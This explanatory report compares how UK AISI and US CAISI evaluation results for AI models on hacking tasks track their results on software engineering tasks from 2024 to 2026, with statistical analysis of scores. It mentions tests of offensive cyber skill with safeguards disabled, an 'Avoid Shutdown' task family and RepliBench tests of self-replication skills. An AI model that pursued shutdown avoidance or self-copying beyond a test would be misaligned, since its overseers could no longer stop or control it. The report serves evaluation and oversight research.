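# How government AI institutes' cyber results compare with their software engineering results over time

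## The institutes, their tests and four ways two series can track each other

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI, or UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test advanced AI models and publish some of the results. Both give successive models hacking and programming tasks. The two kinds of work overlap a good deal because hackers and programmers both have to read unfamiliar code, run it, and recover from their own mistakes. One might therefore expect the two sets of results to rise together. This matters in practice because programming scores for new models are plentiful, while AISI keeps the details of its riskiest tests private to prevent misuse. If cyber results follow software results closely, a programming score gives early warning of hacking ability, but otherwise a direct cyber test is needed.

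### Who runs the tests, and why

The British government founded its institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and launched it at the first AI Safety Summit that November, as eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* reports. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed cyber-attacks among the risks central to the institute's work and ruled out work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said the work would not change, and the cyber testing continued without interruption.

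The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Department of Commerce announced in November 2023 and placed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into CAISI. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described a shift in focus towards the potential of commercial AI, though CAISI would still evaluate safety and vulnerabilities. CAISI stayed within NIST and, according to NIST (2025), became industry's main contact in the US government for testing and joint research.

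Both institutes depend on developers for access to closed models, whose parameters are private. The US institute announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reported. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, the same day UK AISI announced its own partnership with Microsoft. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

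Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, and AISI sometimes gets similar access. For example, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with their cyber safeguards disabled, and published the results on 1 December 2026. Safeguards can make a cyber score understate a model's ability, because a model that refuses to write an exploit fails the task even if it could write one. This seldom happens with software engineering scores, since hardly any model refuses to fix a bug.

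CAISI needs no agreement to test open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. It downloads them from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and runs them on its own cloud servers. Before trusting its results, it reproduces a few of the developer's published scores to rule out a faulty set-up.

The two countries test these skills for different reasons. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which gathers two years of results, treats cyber skills as relevant to both misuse and defence, since attackers and system owners can both use them to find vulnerabilities. It lists software tasks under "autonomy skills", alongside tests of whether a model could copy itself to new computers or carry out simplified AI research. It therefore treats programming as a skill that could contribute to a loss of control over AI. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) adds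 that AISI tests models before and after deployment and shares its findings with developers and national security partners.

CAISI is more interested in competition. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate leading Chinese models and assess the capabilities of "U.S. and adversary AI systems", according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In spring 2026, CAISI evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The cyber and software tests differ in length, difficulty and scoring, and none of these purposes requires them to match.

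The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review backed by many governments, also covers AI and hacking. It evaluates others' published work and runs no test series of its own. AISI and CAISI sometimes assess a model together, as they did in July 2026 with Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

### A hacking task and a programming task

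Many of the hacking tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which, according to The Decoder, a model must find and exploit a vulnerability in a target system to uncover a hidden flag. In a typical challenge, the model might get a command line and a copy of a small program that also runs on a second machine. The program has a flaw, such as an input field that accepts more characters than the memory behind it can hold. The model has to find the flaw, build an input that takes control of the program, and read the flag, a short string of text stored in a file on the second machine. A script then checks the string the model submits. CAISI's cyber benchmark CTF-Archive-Diamond consists of 285 difficult challenges of this kind from a teaching platform that Arizona State University developed.

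Challenges of this sort are scored only as solved or not solved, but ExploitBench, a public benchmark that CAISI also runs, gives credit for partial progress. It has 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each one, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. Sixteen markers record how far it gets, from reaching the faulty code and crashing the engine, through reading and writing memory at will, to running code of its choice. The score is the share of markers the model reaches across all 41 vulnerabilities.

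On the software side, SWE-bench Verified consists of real bug reports from open-source Python projects such as Django and matplotlib. The model gets the project's code and the bug report and edits the code to fix the bug, then CAISI runs the relevant tests. The tasks are larger in CAISI's own PortBench, which it keeps unpublished so that AI developers cannot train on it. The model must rewrite a working command-line tool in a different programming language, and its score is the share of hidden test cases that the new version passes.

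Under these scoring rules, the same percentage means different things on different tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 39.3% on CTF-Archive-Diamond and 41.7% on PortBench. The first score means it solved about 112 challenges outright. It could have earned the second without finishing a single port, if each rewritten tool passed about two fifths of its tests. The similar scores therefore don't show that GLM-5.2 is about equally good at both.

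### How an attempt runs

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and lets it work in steps. CAISI uses a simple scaffold, the ReAct agent in Inspect, AISI's testing software. The model reasons about what to do, calls a tool such as a command line, reads the output, and repeats these steps until it submits an answer or runs out of budget.

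The budget is usually a cap on tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. UK AISI notes that such caps keep tests affordable and comparable, but rely on the assumption that a larger budget would not change the result much. In July 2026, AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on narrow cyber tasks, which are self-contained exercises that each test one skill. It allowed 100 million on its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the model must carry out a multi-step attack.

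CAISI counts tokens differently, weighting them roughly by cost. A token the model writes counts in full, a token of new input counts 23%, and every token of input, including text the model rereads at each step, counts a further 2%. Suppose a model working on a bug writes 200,000 tokens, takes in 400,000 tokens of new material and reads 10 million tokens in total because it rereads the conversation at every step. Its weighted total is 200,000 + 92,000 + 200,000 = 492,000 tokens, just under CAISI's cap of 500,000 for SWE-bench Verified. The cap is one million for CTF-Archive-Diamond and PortBench, while ExploitBench instead limits the model to 300 messages. Budgets and scaffolds can both change scores, so a cyber result and a software result are comparable only to the extent that their test conditions are similar.

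Models can behave differently each time they attempt a task, so the institutes repeat attempts. In its *Trends Report*, UK AISI normally ran each task ten times per model. A task with three successes in ten attempts has a success rate of 0.3, and the model's score is the average of these rates over all tasks. The standard error, the usual measure of how far the score might be off by chance, is the standard deviation of the task rates divided by the square root of the number of tasks. Adding more tasks shrinks the standard error, while repeating the same tasks does little once the rate for each is well known.

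### Four levels of difficulty

AISI grades its cyber tasks by the human experience they require. The figures in the last column come from UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which used 70 narrow tasks from a full suite of 96 so that new models could be compared with old ones.

| Level | Cybersecurity experience | Typical person | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
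| Technical non-expert | Little or none | Data analyst or engineer | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years | Early-career professional, less skilled hacker for hire | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | Ransomware developer, security operations analyst | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | Veteran with deep knowledge of several areas | 8 |

The expert level has only eight tasks, so its average success rate is noisy. If the success rates of individual tasks have a standard deviation of 0.4, which is plausible when a model solves some tasks nearly always and others nearly never, the standard error of the average is 0.4/√8, or about 14 percentage points. Over all 70 tasks it would be about 5 points. A modest change at expert level may therefore be due to chance.

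The fixed set of 70 tasks also addresses the problem that scores from different stages of AISI's cyber testing can't simply be joined into one series. AISI has kept making these tests harder since 2023. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a move "from chat-based probing, to capture-the-flag challenges" and then to simulated attacks with many steps.

AISI sorts its software tasks by how long experts estimate a human expert would need, for example an hour or more, rather than by level of experience. The two measures can differ because a short task may still require years of experience. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability. It puts both domains on a scale of hours, and UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses one for cyber.

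### Odds and log-odds

Where only success rates are available, percentage points are a poor measure of pace. A five-point gain from 5% to 10% doubles the number of tasks a model solves, while the same gain from 50% to 55% raises it by a tenth.

The difference is clearer in the odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, p/(1 − p). Going from 5% to 10% raises the odds from 0.053 to 0.111, a factor of about 2.1, while going from 50% to 55% raises them from 1 to 1.22, a factor of only 1.2. To match the first model's proportional gain in odds, the second would have had to reach 68%.

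Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and they turn these factors into distances we can add and subtract. The first rise is 0.75 units and the second is 0.20, so the first model made nearly four times as much progress on this scale. The scale is symmetrical, so going from 90% to 95% is also a rise of 0.75, because it halves the failures. CAISI's capability score, a single number for a model across many benchmarks, uses the same idea, with 400 points representing a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task. The two rises are 130 and 35 points on that scale.

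Converting an average score to log-odds is exact only when all the tasks are equally hard. If half the tasks in a suite are trivial for current models and the other half are far too hard, the average is 50%, and a new model with double the odds on every task would hardly change it. The log-odds of a published average are therefore a rough guide to the pace of progress, and roughest for suites that mix very easy and very hard tasks.

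### Four senses of tracking

"The cyber results track the software results" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own evidence.

Two series move at the *same pace* if they rise by the same amount over the same period, in a unit that suits both, such as log-odds or the doubling time of a time horizon. They *jump at the same time* if the models that leap above the earlier trend in one domain also do so in the other, even if the two slopes differ. They give the *same ranking* if they put the same models in the same order, which doesn't depend on any trend. They show the *same lag* if one group of models trails another by the same number of months in both domains. For example, an open-weight model's lag is the number of months between its release and that of the closed model it matches.

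An invented example shows how these can come apart. Models A, B and C are closed, and D is open-weight.

| Model | Release | Cyber success | Software success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | January, year 1 | 10% | 25% |
| B | July, year 1 | 25% | 30% |
| C | January, year 2 | 50% | 75% |
| D (open-weight) | January, year 2 | 26% | 26% |

From A to C, the odds of success grow by a factor of nine in both fields, from 1/9 to 1 in cyber and from 1/3 to 3 in software. In percentage points, software gains more, 50 against 40. The timing also differs. Cyber odds triple with B and triple again with C, while software odds rise by less than a third with B and then sevenfold with C, so anyone watching only the software scores in July would have missed a large change in hacking ability.

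The models rank similarly in both domains. Five of the six pairs are in the same order, and only B and D change places. But D's lag doubles from six months in cyber, where it has just passed B, to twelve months in software, where it has passed only A.

That last difference can arise even if D is not lopsided. A lag in months is the gap in ability divided by the leaders' rate of improvement. If an open-weight model is 120 points behind in both domains, and the leaders gain 20 points a month in one and 10 in the other, the lags are six months and twelve months. A short lag may therefore mean that the followers are close behind in ability, or only that the leaders are improving fast.

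The published results are better evidence for some of the four senses than for others. The *Trends Report* from UK AISI does not name the models, and many of its charts track the best result so far, so a model that sets no record does not change the line. These charts can help in judging pace and jumps, but they cannot support a ranking. They also plot each model at its first release date even where AISI tested a later version, which AISI says may make progress before 2025 look slower than it was. CAISI names its models and reports cyber and software engineering results side by side, so the evidence on ranking has to come mainly from its tables.

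## The institutes' joint tests of 2024 and 2025

The two institutes first published cyber and software results for the same models in 2024. That year, the best models failed most of AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks. By 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in AISI's narrow suite, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The old results are still useful for directly comparing a named model's cyber gain with its software gain.

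### Five anonymous models in May 2024

UK AISI's first public results came from tests it ran in April 2024 on publicly available models. *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024) covers five models under colour names. The models attempted 83 hacking challenges for high-school students and 12 for university students. The most capable models solved more than half of the high-school challenges. They could sometimes reverse engineer a file in the university challenges but made no progress on any other kind of problem. AISI also wrote ten private challenges, and the models did about as well on those, so memorised solutions probably don't explain the scores.

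AISI also gave some of the models "agent" tasks, mainly in software engineering. An expert would need less than an hour for the short ones, such as fixing a fault on a Linux machine, and between four and 20 hours for many of the long ones, such as building a web app. The Purple and Blue models completed 20–40% of the short tasks and none of the long ones. The Green model completed less than 10% of the short tasks.

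In both domains, the models managed some easy tasks and almost no hard ones. The percentages are not comparable, because AISI counted a hacking challenge as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, but averaged the short agent tasks over ten runs. A model with an independent 25% chance of success on each attempt at every task would solve about 58% of tasks at least once in three attempts (1 − 0.75³). Models that solved "more than half" of the hacking challenges and "20–40%" of the software tasks could therefore be equally reliable in both domains.

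### How the joint tests worked

In November 2024, US AISI (now CAISI) and UK AISI (2024) published a joint test of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released on 22 October. A month later they published one of OpenAI's o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The institutes had access to both models before release and ran separate tests, so each model has two sets of cyber results and two sets of software results.

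For cyber, AISI used 47 capture-the-flag challenges, 32 of them private. In November, 29 were at technical non-expert level, 14 were at apprentice level, and only a handful were above apprentice level. The US institute used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from four professional-level competitions. Both institutes gave a model ten attempts at each challenge and reported pass@10, the share of challenges solved at least once.

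AISI's software tasks included setting up a simple web service, repairing Linux servers and fixing bugs in small code libraries. AISI grouped similar tasks into families and reported the average success rate per attempt, usually from ten attempts. The US institute used MLAgentBench, which is closer to AI research than to ordinary programming. Each task requires a model to improve a machine-learning system, such as one that identifies sea creatures in photographs. The starting system scores 0% and the best human result scores 100%. The US institute averaged five attempts per task in November and ten in December.

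The institutes compared the upgraded Sonnet with the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and, on Cybench only, o1-preview. When they tested o1, they added the upgraded Sonnet to these reference models.

### The cyber and software gains side by side

The table sets each new model against the best reference model on the same test, with the difference in percentage points in brackets.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet v. best reference | o1 v. best reference |
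|---|---|---|
| AISI cyber, technical non-expert (pass@10) | 90% v. 82% (+8) | 79% v. 90% (−11) |
| AISI cyber, apprentice (pass@10) | 36% v. 29% (+7) | 46% v. 46% (0) |
| Cybench (pass@10) | 32.5% v. 35% (−2.5) | 45% v. 35% (+10) |
| AISI software engineering (average attempt) | 66% v. 64% (+2) | 50% v. 67% (−17) |
| MLAgentBench (average attempt) | 57% v. 46% (+11) | 48% v. 49% (−1) |

Two of these figures are uncertain because the institutes published conflicting numbers. The November reference score on MLAgentBench is 48% in their summary and 46% in the detailed results, and o1's apprentice score is 46% in one place and 36% in another. For o1, 46% is more likely to be right, because AISI had 13 apprentice tasks in December and solving a whole number of them can't give 36%.

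In AISI's tests, the upgraded Sonnet improved in both domains, but more in cyber. Its score on one set of cyber tasks rose from 82% to 90%, a gain of 0.68 on the log-odds scale, while its software engineering score rose from 64% to 66%, a gain of 0.09. But the cyber gains amount to only two more tasks out of 29 in that set and one more out of 14 in another. The standard error is about 6 points for the 90% score on 29 tasks and about 13 points for a 36% score on 14.

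The American results point the other way. On Cybench, the upgraded Sonnet solved 13 challenges and the best reference model solved 14, although the upgraded Sonnet was slightly ahead when scores were averaged over all attempts, at 26.5% against 25.8% for o1-preview. On MLAgentBench it gained 11 points, but the stated standard errors were 7 points for the new model and 5 for the old, and the US institute found no statistically significant improvement.

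Two of the differences for o1 are harder to attribute to chance. On Cybench, o1 solved every challenge that any reference model solved, and it solved four that the upgraded Sonnet did not. If chance alone had decided which of the two models solved each of those four, the same model would have solved all four one time in eight, so the result is weak evidence of a real difference.

The software deficit is clearer. Across AISI's seven task families, o1 averaged 50% and the upgraded Sonnet 67%, and o1 did worse in six of the seven. The 17-point gap has a standard error of about 6. Some of the gap may come from the early version of o1 that the institutes received, which had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. The institutes adjusted their prompts and added ways to recover from errors, but warned that a version better optimised for tools might score higher on many tests. About 7 of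 the 17 points come from one family, Bugged Tools, in which a model has to work with tools that may be faulty. In that family, o1 succeeded 24% of the time and the upgraded Sonnet 72%.

In AISI's tests, the upgraded Sonnet's cyber and software results moved in the same direction, and o1 did not beat the best reference model in either domain. The US institute's cyber and software results went in opposite directions for each model. One possible reason is that AISI's software tasks involve a lot of command-line work on Linux machines, as hacking does, while tuning an image classifier takes other skills. With so few tasks, the difference between the institutes could equally be due to chance.

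The two cyber tests also gave conflicting results. Compared with the best reference model, o1 scored 11 points lower on AISI's non-expert tasks and 10 points higher on Cybench. The three Cybench challenges that only o1 solved were all in cryptography, so a model that is strong in cryptography may score much better on one set of hacking tasks than on another.

In the o1 report, AISI wrote that skill at planning and executing cyber-attacks was "expected to correlate" with performance on long software tasks. The results couldn't test this, because o1 failed every attack-planning and execution task at apprentice level or above, and AISI had only three families of long software tasks.

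### The same models a month apart

The institutes used the upgraded Sonnet as a reference model for o1 and kept the older Sonnet, so both Sonnet models have scores in both reports.

| Test | Model | November 2024 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (pass@10) | Upgraded Sonnet | 32.5% | 35% |
| AISI cyber, apprentice (pass@10) | Upgraded Sonnet | 36% | 46% |
| AISI software engineering | Upgraded Sonnet | 66% | 67% |
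| AISI software engineering | Older Sonnet | 64% | 55% |
| MLAgentBench | Upgraded Sonnet | 57% | 49% |
| MLAgentBench | Older Sonnet | 46% | 30% |

(The older Sonnet's 55% is the average of its seven family scores. The same calculation reproduces the published 50% for o1 and 67% for the upgraded Sonnet.)

The older Sonnet gives a cleaner comparison because the institutes tested the same version both times. Its MLAgentBench score fell by 16 points, which is more than either new model's lead over the best reference model on any of the five tests compared above. Between the two tests, the US institute doubled the number of attempts, raised the message limit from 60 to 100 and capped total tool time at two hours. It also appears to have dropped a task on predicting house prices, which is missing from the December results. Removing that task lowers the November average only from 46% to 44%, so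 most of the fall must come from the other changes or from chance.

AISI's software test also changed, and in December it included a family of tasks called Avoid Shutdown, in which the model must keep a program working while an adversary tries to stop it. Both Sonnets succeeded only about a fifth of the time. The upgraded model's lead over the older one in software grew from 2 points to 12, more than its lead at either cyber level in November. So whether cyber or software seemed to have improved more depended on the month of the test.

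### How far results depend on the tester's settings

In 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies, examined this problem in its third joint exercise. It published the results in July, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). AISI led the cyber part and ran the tests with the EU AI Office and Australia.

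The testers ran two anonymous open models, E and F, on Cybench and on Intercode, a set of 79 easier hacking tasks. Each model started with ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026). The testers then changed one setting at a time.

The choice of benchmark had the largest effect on success rates. In the baseline runs for the prompt comparison, Model E succeeded on 67.5% of Intercode attempts and 10.5% of Cybench attempts, while Model F succeeded on 56.5% and 8.2%. Changing the prompt moved these averages by less than 6 percentage points. Removing one of the models' tools also had little effect on average, since they usually found an alternative, such as running Python from the command line.

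Doubling the token budget hardly helped either. Model E had used up its tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but mostly by repeating itself. Seah and colleagues caution that a low limit might hold back more capable models.

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. As it rose from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39% in relative terms, while Model F's barely changed. (The list of key findings swaps the two models.) Model F ran with extra limits on unlikely words, which may have kept its score steady. Using a single temperature for all models, as the joint tests of 2024 did, can therefore favour one model over another.

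The scoring method also affects the comparison. Model F solved 57% of the Intercode tasks in some attempts but not others, as did Model E with 49%. These tasks count as full successes under pass@10 but only as partial successes in an average over attempts. In the 2024 reports, AISI's headline figures used pass@10 for cyber and the average for software, which makes the cyber scores look higher.

Some failures came from faults in the test environment rather than from the models' lack of skill. On Intercode, 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's showed signs of such a fault, like a missing file or a service that didn't respond. One task gave the wrong file name, which alone caused four of ten attempts to fail.

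UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* cites a stronger conclusion from the network's earlier exercises, that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes". The 2025 cyber results support this for the choice of tasks and, in one model, for temperature. The exercise had no software engineering tests, so it can't show whether software engineering scores are more or less sensitive to the same changes.

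### Why these results don't form a trend

Measuring a trend requires the same tasks, scored in the same way, for a series of models. The May 2024 models are anonymous and mostly faced other tasks. The two joint tests cover models released about six weeks apart by different companies, and the task sets changed in between. Even Cybench, which appears in both joint tests and in the network's exercise, doesn't give a usable series. In order of publication, the average success per attempt was 26.5% for the upgraded Sonnet, 34.5% for o1 and about 10% for Model E. The last figure is lower because the network tested weaker models, not because hacking ability declined over time. The institutes warned against using their comparisons to rank models, partly because a scaffold can suit one model better than another.

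AISI seems to have moved away from publishing results in both domains for named models. The two joint tests were still its only published performance tests of named models when Raconteur profiled the institute. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* later covered both domains over two years but didn't name the models, and its 2026 posts on models such as Claude Mythos Preview dealt with cyber. CAISI still publishes scores in both domains for named models, mostly Chinese ones. Both institutes also kept working with developers in other ways. OpenAI cites tests of its safeguards against biological misuse and of the security of its products.

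## AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report: success by difficulty level and on hour-long software tasks

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published on 18 December 2025, covers several years of tests on more than 30 models and charts hacking and programming results separately. In late 2023, the best models nearly always failed both apprentice-level hacking tasks and software tasks that would take a person more than an hour. By the summer of 2025, they succeeded in about half of attempts at the hacking tasks and 42% of attempts at the software tasks.

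### How AISI built the charts

The report covers language models released between 2022 and October 2025. AISI began testing in November 2023, so it must have tested the earliest models some time after they came out. Each chart plots average success rates against release dates, with a line for the best score so far.

AISI left out the names of models and companies because it wanted to show broad trends rather than compare developers. The charts do mark reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. The headline charts use what AISI calls representative subsets of its full set of tasks.

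The error bars show the standard error over a model's tasks, and the model usually attempted each task ten times. If a level had five tasks and a model succeeded ten, nine, three, zero and zero times out of ten, its success rates would be 1, 0.9, 0.3, 0 and 0, which average 0.44 with a standard deviation of 0.48. Dividing 0.48 by √5 gives 0.22, so the chart would show 44% with a bar extending 22 percentage points either way. With 25 tasks and the same spread, the bar would extend about 10 points either way.

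This formula treats every task as an independent observation. If several tasks need nearly the same skill, a model will tend to pass or fail them together, so the real uncertainty is larger than the error bar shows. This may especially affect the software results, because AISI's 2024 software tests grouped similar tasks into families.

AISI acknowledges that its scores may understate what the models can do. It often couldn't fine-tune them, didn't give them as much computing time as they could have used, and only sometimes adapted the scaffold to a particular model. When AISI adapted the scaffold to one leading model, the cyber score rose by nearly 10 points. The cyber and software engineering scores may therefore be too low by different amounts.

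### Hacking tasks at four levels

The cyber chart has one line for each of AISI's four difficulty levels. The table combines the figures in the text with the milestones AISI marked on the chart in the PDF edition.

| Level | Best average success rate |
|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Above 20% from the last quarter of 2022 |
| Apprentice | Under 9% in late 2023, just over 10% in early 2024, above 20% from the last quarter of 2024, 50% in the third quarter of 2025 |
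| Practitioner | Rising, but AISI marks no milestone |
| Expert | No success until the second quarter of 2025, when a model completed a task for the first time |

The expert milestone is a low bar. AISI's July 2026 cyber set had eight expert tasks. If the 2025 set was the same size, a model could have reached the milestone with one success in 80 attempts, an average of just over 1%. The report's summary describes progress from apprentice-level tasks in 2023 to expert-level tasks in 2025. This means that models had started to complete tasks at those levels, but not necessarily that they could do so reliably.

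Only the apprentice level has enough published figures to show how the pace changed. Between early and late 2024, the best score rose from just over 10% to above 20%, which roughly doubles the odds of success. It reached 50% about nine months later, which would be a fourfold rise in the odds if it had started from exactly 20%. Progress seems to have sped up, but the late 2024 score is known only to be above 20%. If it was really 30%, the odds rose almost fourfold in the first period and little more than twofold in the second.

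These scores are lower than the 36% and 46% that the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved at apprentice level in the joint tests of late 2024. This is partly because those tests reported pass@10, while the *Trends Report* averages over all attempts.

AISI defines "apprentice" in two different ways. The summary equates it with less than one year of experience, while the glossary says one to three years and at least university-level knowledge of security. The glossary's definition makes more sense, because under the summary's, someone in their first year would fit the technical non-expert level just as well. The expert level is also described inconsistently. The UK government's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the first expert-level task required "up to 10 years of experience", but the glossary sets the minimum at ten. These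 differences don't change any score, since the tasks are the same, but they affect how impressive a score sounds. Scoring 50% on tasks for someone a few months into the job is a weaker result than scoring 50% on tasks for someone with three years of experience.

### The cyber series after 2025

UK AISI continued the cyber series in its April 2026 post on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, this time naming the models. The post charts results at the non-expert and apprentice levels for models from GPT-3.5 Turbo onwards. The chart starts in November 2022, so GPT-3.5 Turbo is probably the unnamed model that first passed 20% on non-expert tasks in the *Trends Report*.

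According to UC Today, Mythos Preview completed more than 85% of the apprentice-level tasks, broadly in line with other leading models. A rise from 50% to 85% in about eight months multiplies the odds of success by almost six. The odds therefore doubled roughly every three months, compared with about every six months between late 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. AISI kept the cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt for these two levels but cut the number of attempts from ten to five for models from GPT-5 onwards. This makes each score a little noisier but shouldn't bias it.

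Progress at the expert level is harder to track. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. At the expert and practitioner levels, AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, 20 times the cap on the easier tasks, and included only models released since August 2025. The larger token budget may explain some of the apparent gain since the first expert success.

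The post covers only cyber, so it doesn't show whether progress in programming also sped up between 2025 and 2026. A comparison of AISI's own cyber and programming series has to stop in 2025.

### Software tasks in three length bands

AISI sorted its software tasks into three bands by estimated length: 15 seconds to 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, and over an hour. AISI describes the tasks as "well-scoped", so they test whether a model can reach a defined goal rather than whether it can interpret a vague request.

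On tasks longer than an hour, the best models' success rate rose from under 5% in late 2023 to 42% in mid-2025. For the two bands of shorter tasks, AISI says only that success has increased significantly since 2022.

The government's press release calls the tasks in the longest band "hour-long", but this band has no upper limit. The average success rate in this band depends on how many tasks take slightly more than an hour and how many take much longer. A model could score 42% by completing nearly all the tasks of one to two hours and almost none of the longer ones, or by having roughly even chances on every task. The band's boundary is also uncertain because the task lengths are estimates. If experts estimated 70 minutes for a task that takes people 50, the task is in the wrong band and probably raises the average.

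### Comparing the two rises

The apprentice level and the longest software band make the most natural pair, since both have published figures for late 2023 and for 2025.

| Series | Start | End | Gain in points | Odds at start | Odds at end | Growth in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level hacking | under 9%, late 2023 | 50%, third quarter of 2025 | over 41 | under 0.099 | 1 | over 10-fold |
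| Software tasks of more than an hour | under 5%, late 2023 | 42%, mid-2025 | over 37 | under 0.053 | 0.72 | almost 14-fold or more |

Hacking gained slightly more in percentage points, but software gained more in odds because it started from a lower base. On the log-odds scale, the rises are about 2.3 units for hacking and 2.6 for software. With the rounder figure of 40% that AISI uses in its text, software's odds grew about 13-fold.

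If "late 2023" means November, the hacking figure covers about 21 months and the software figure about 19. On that assumption, the odds of success doubled about every six months in hacking and at least every five months in software. These are doublings of the odds, not of the length of task that a model can complete.

Chance could explain a difference of this size. If AISI had 25 apprentice tasks, as it did in July 2026, the 50% score could easily be off by 10 points. The odds of success would have grown less than sevenfold since late 2023 if the true rate were 40%, and 15-fold if it were 60%. The odds on the software tasks grew almost 14-fold, which is within this range even before allowing for error in the software scores.

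Both growth figures are lower bounds, because AISI gives the starting rates only as "under" some number. The hacking figure is probably close to the actual growth. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the starting rate as 9%, without the "under", and the best score in early 2024 was still just over 10%. Measured from that later score, the rise is almost ninefold.

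The software figure could be much too low. AISI says that models in late 2023 "could almost never complete" these tasks, which would fit a success rate of 4% or 1%. If the rate was 1%, the odds of success grew more than 70-fold by mid-2025, and the log-odds rose nearly twice as much as they did in hacking. Hacking is therefore unlikely to have improved much faster than programming over this period, but it may have improved a good deal more slowly.

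The similarity between the cyber and software results is less informative than it looks, partly because AISI graded both sets of tasks from easy to hard. As models improve, they master the easy tasks early and keep failing the hardest ones, so at any given time success rates are rising quickly for some group in the middle. Headlines tend to feature that group. Almost any skill in which models improved a lot between 2023 and 2025 would include a group of tasks on which they went from rarely succeeding to succeeding about half the time.

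A third series in the same report rose at about the same pace. It comes from RepliBench, AISI's test of skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers, such as buying computing power from a cloud provider or passing an identity check. On 11 of these tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models had passed 60%. The odds of success grew at least 28-fold in a little over two years, doubling about every six months or faster. Hacking and programming may therefore have risen together because models got better at most kinds of computer work, rather than because the two skills are especially close. If so, programming scores would still be a useful warning sign of hacking ability on average, but they would be less reliable for a model whose developer had trained it hard on one of the two skills.

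### Years of experience and hours of work

AISI's cyber levels, which are based on experience, cannot be converted into the hours of its software bands. A veteran might break a faulty encryption scheme in 20 minutes by recognising a rare mistake that an apprentice would never spot. Moving a large website to a new database might take a full day even though every step is routine.

The scales therefore respond to different kinds of improvement. A model that gains specialist knowledge, such as how browsers manage memory, can start solving expert-level hacking tasks without getting any better at long software projects. UK AISI's narrow cyber tasks cover vulnerability research, reverse engineering, web exploitation and cryptography, all of which reward specialist knowledge. Getting better at keeping track of work for several hours will help a model most on long software tasks, and may help little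 on apprentice-level hacking tasks if most of them are short.

The pairing of apprentice-level hacking tasks with software tasks of more than an hour is arbitrary, because nothing ensures that they are equally hard. Practitioner-level tasks might be just as good a match for the long software tasks, and they would give a different growth figure. Models rarely succeeded at either apprentice-level or long software tasks in late 2023, so that pair at least starts from similar success rates. But those rates depend on which tasks AISI happened to write for each level, as well as on the models' abilities.

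Measuring hacking tasks in hours too would make the comparison fairer, and AISI does this in one chart. The length of hacking task that the best models complete half the time doubled roughly every eight months and passed an hour by mid-2025. That is close to the software result, since the best models then completed 42% of tasks longer than an hour. The two figures still measure different things, because the first is a task length and the second is an average success rate across all tasks longer than an hour.

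### Which models were behind the rises

A programming score is a useful warning about hacking only if models that do well at one also do well at the other. The *Trends Report* can't establish whether they do. Suppose company X always had the best hacking model and company Y always had the best programming model. The two trend lines could rise together for years even if X's models were mediocre at programming and Y's were mediocre at hacking. A high programming score for a new model from Y would then be weak evidence of whether it could hack.

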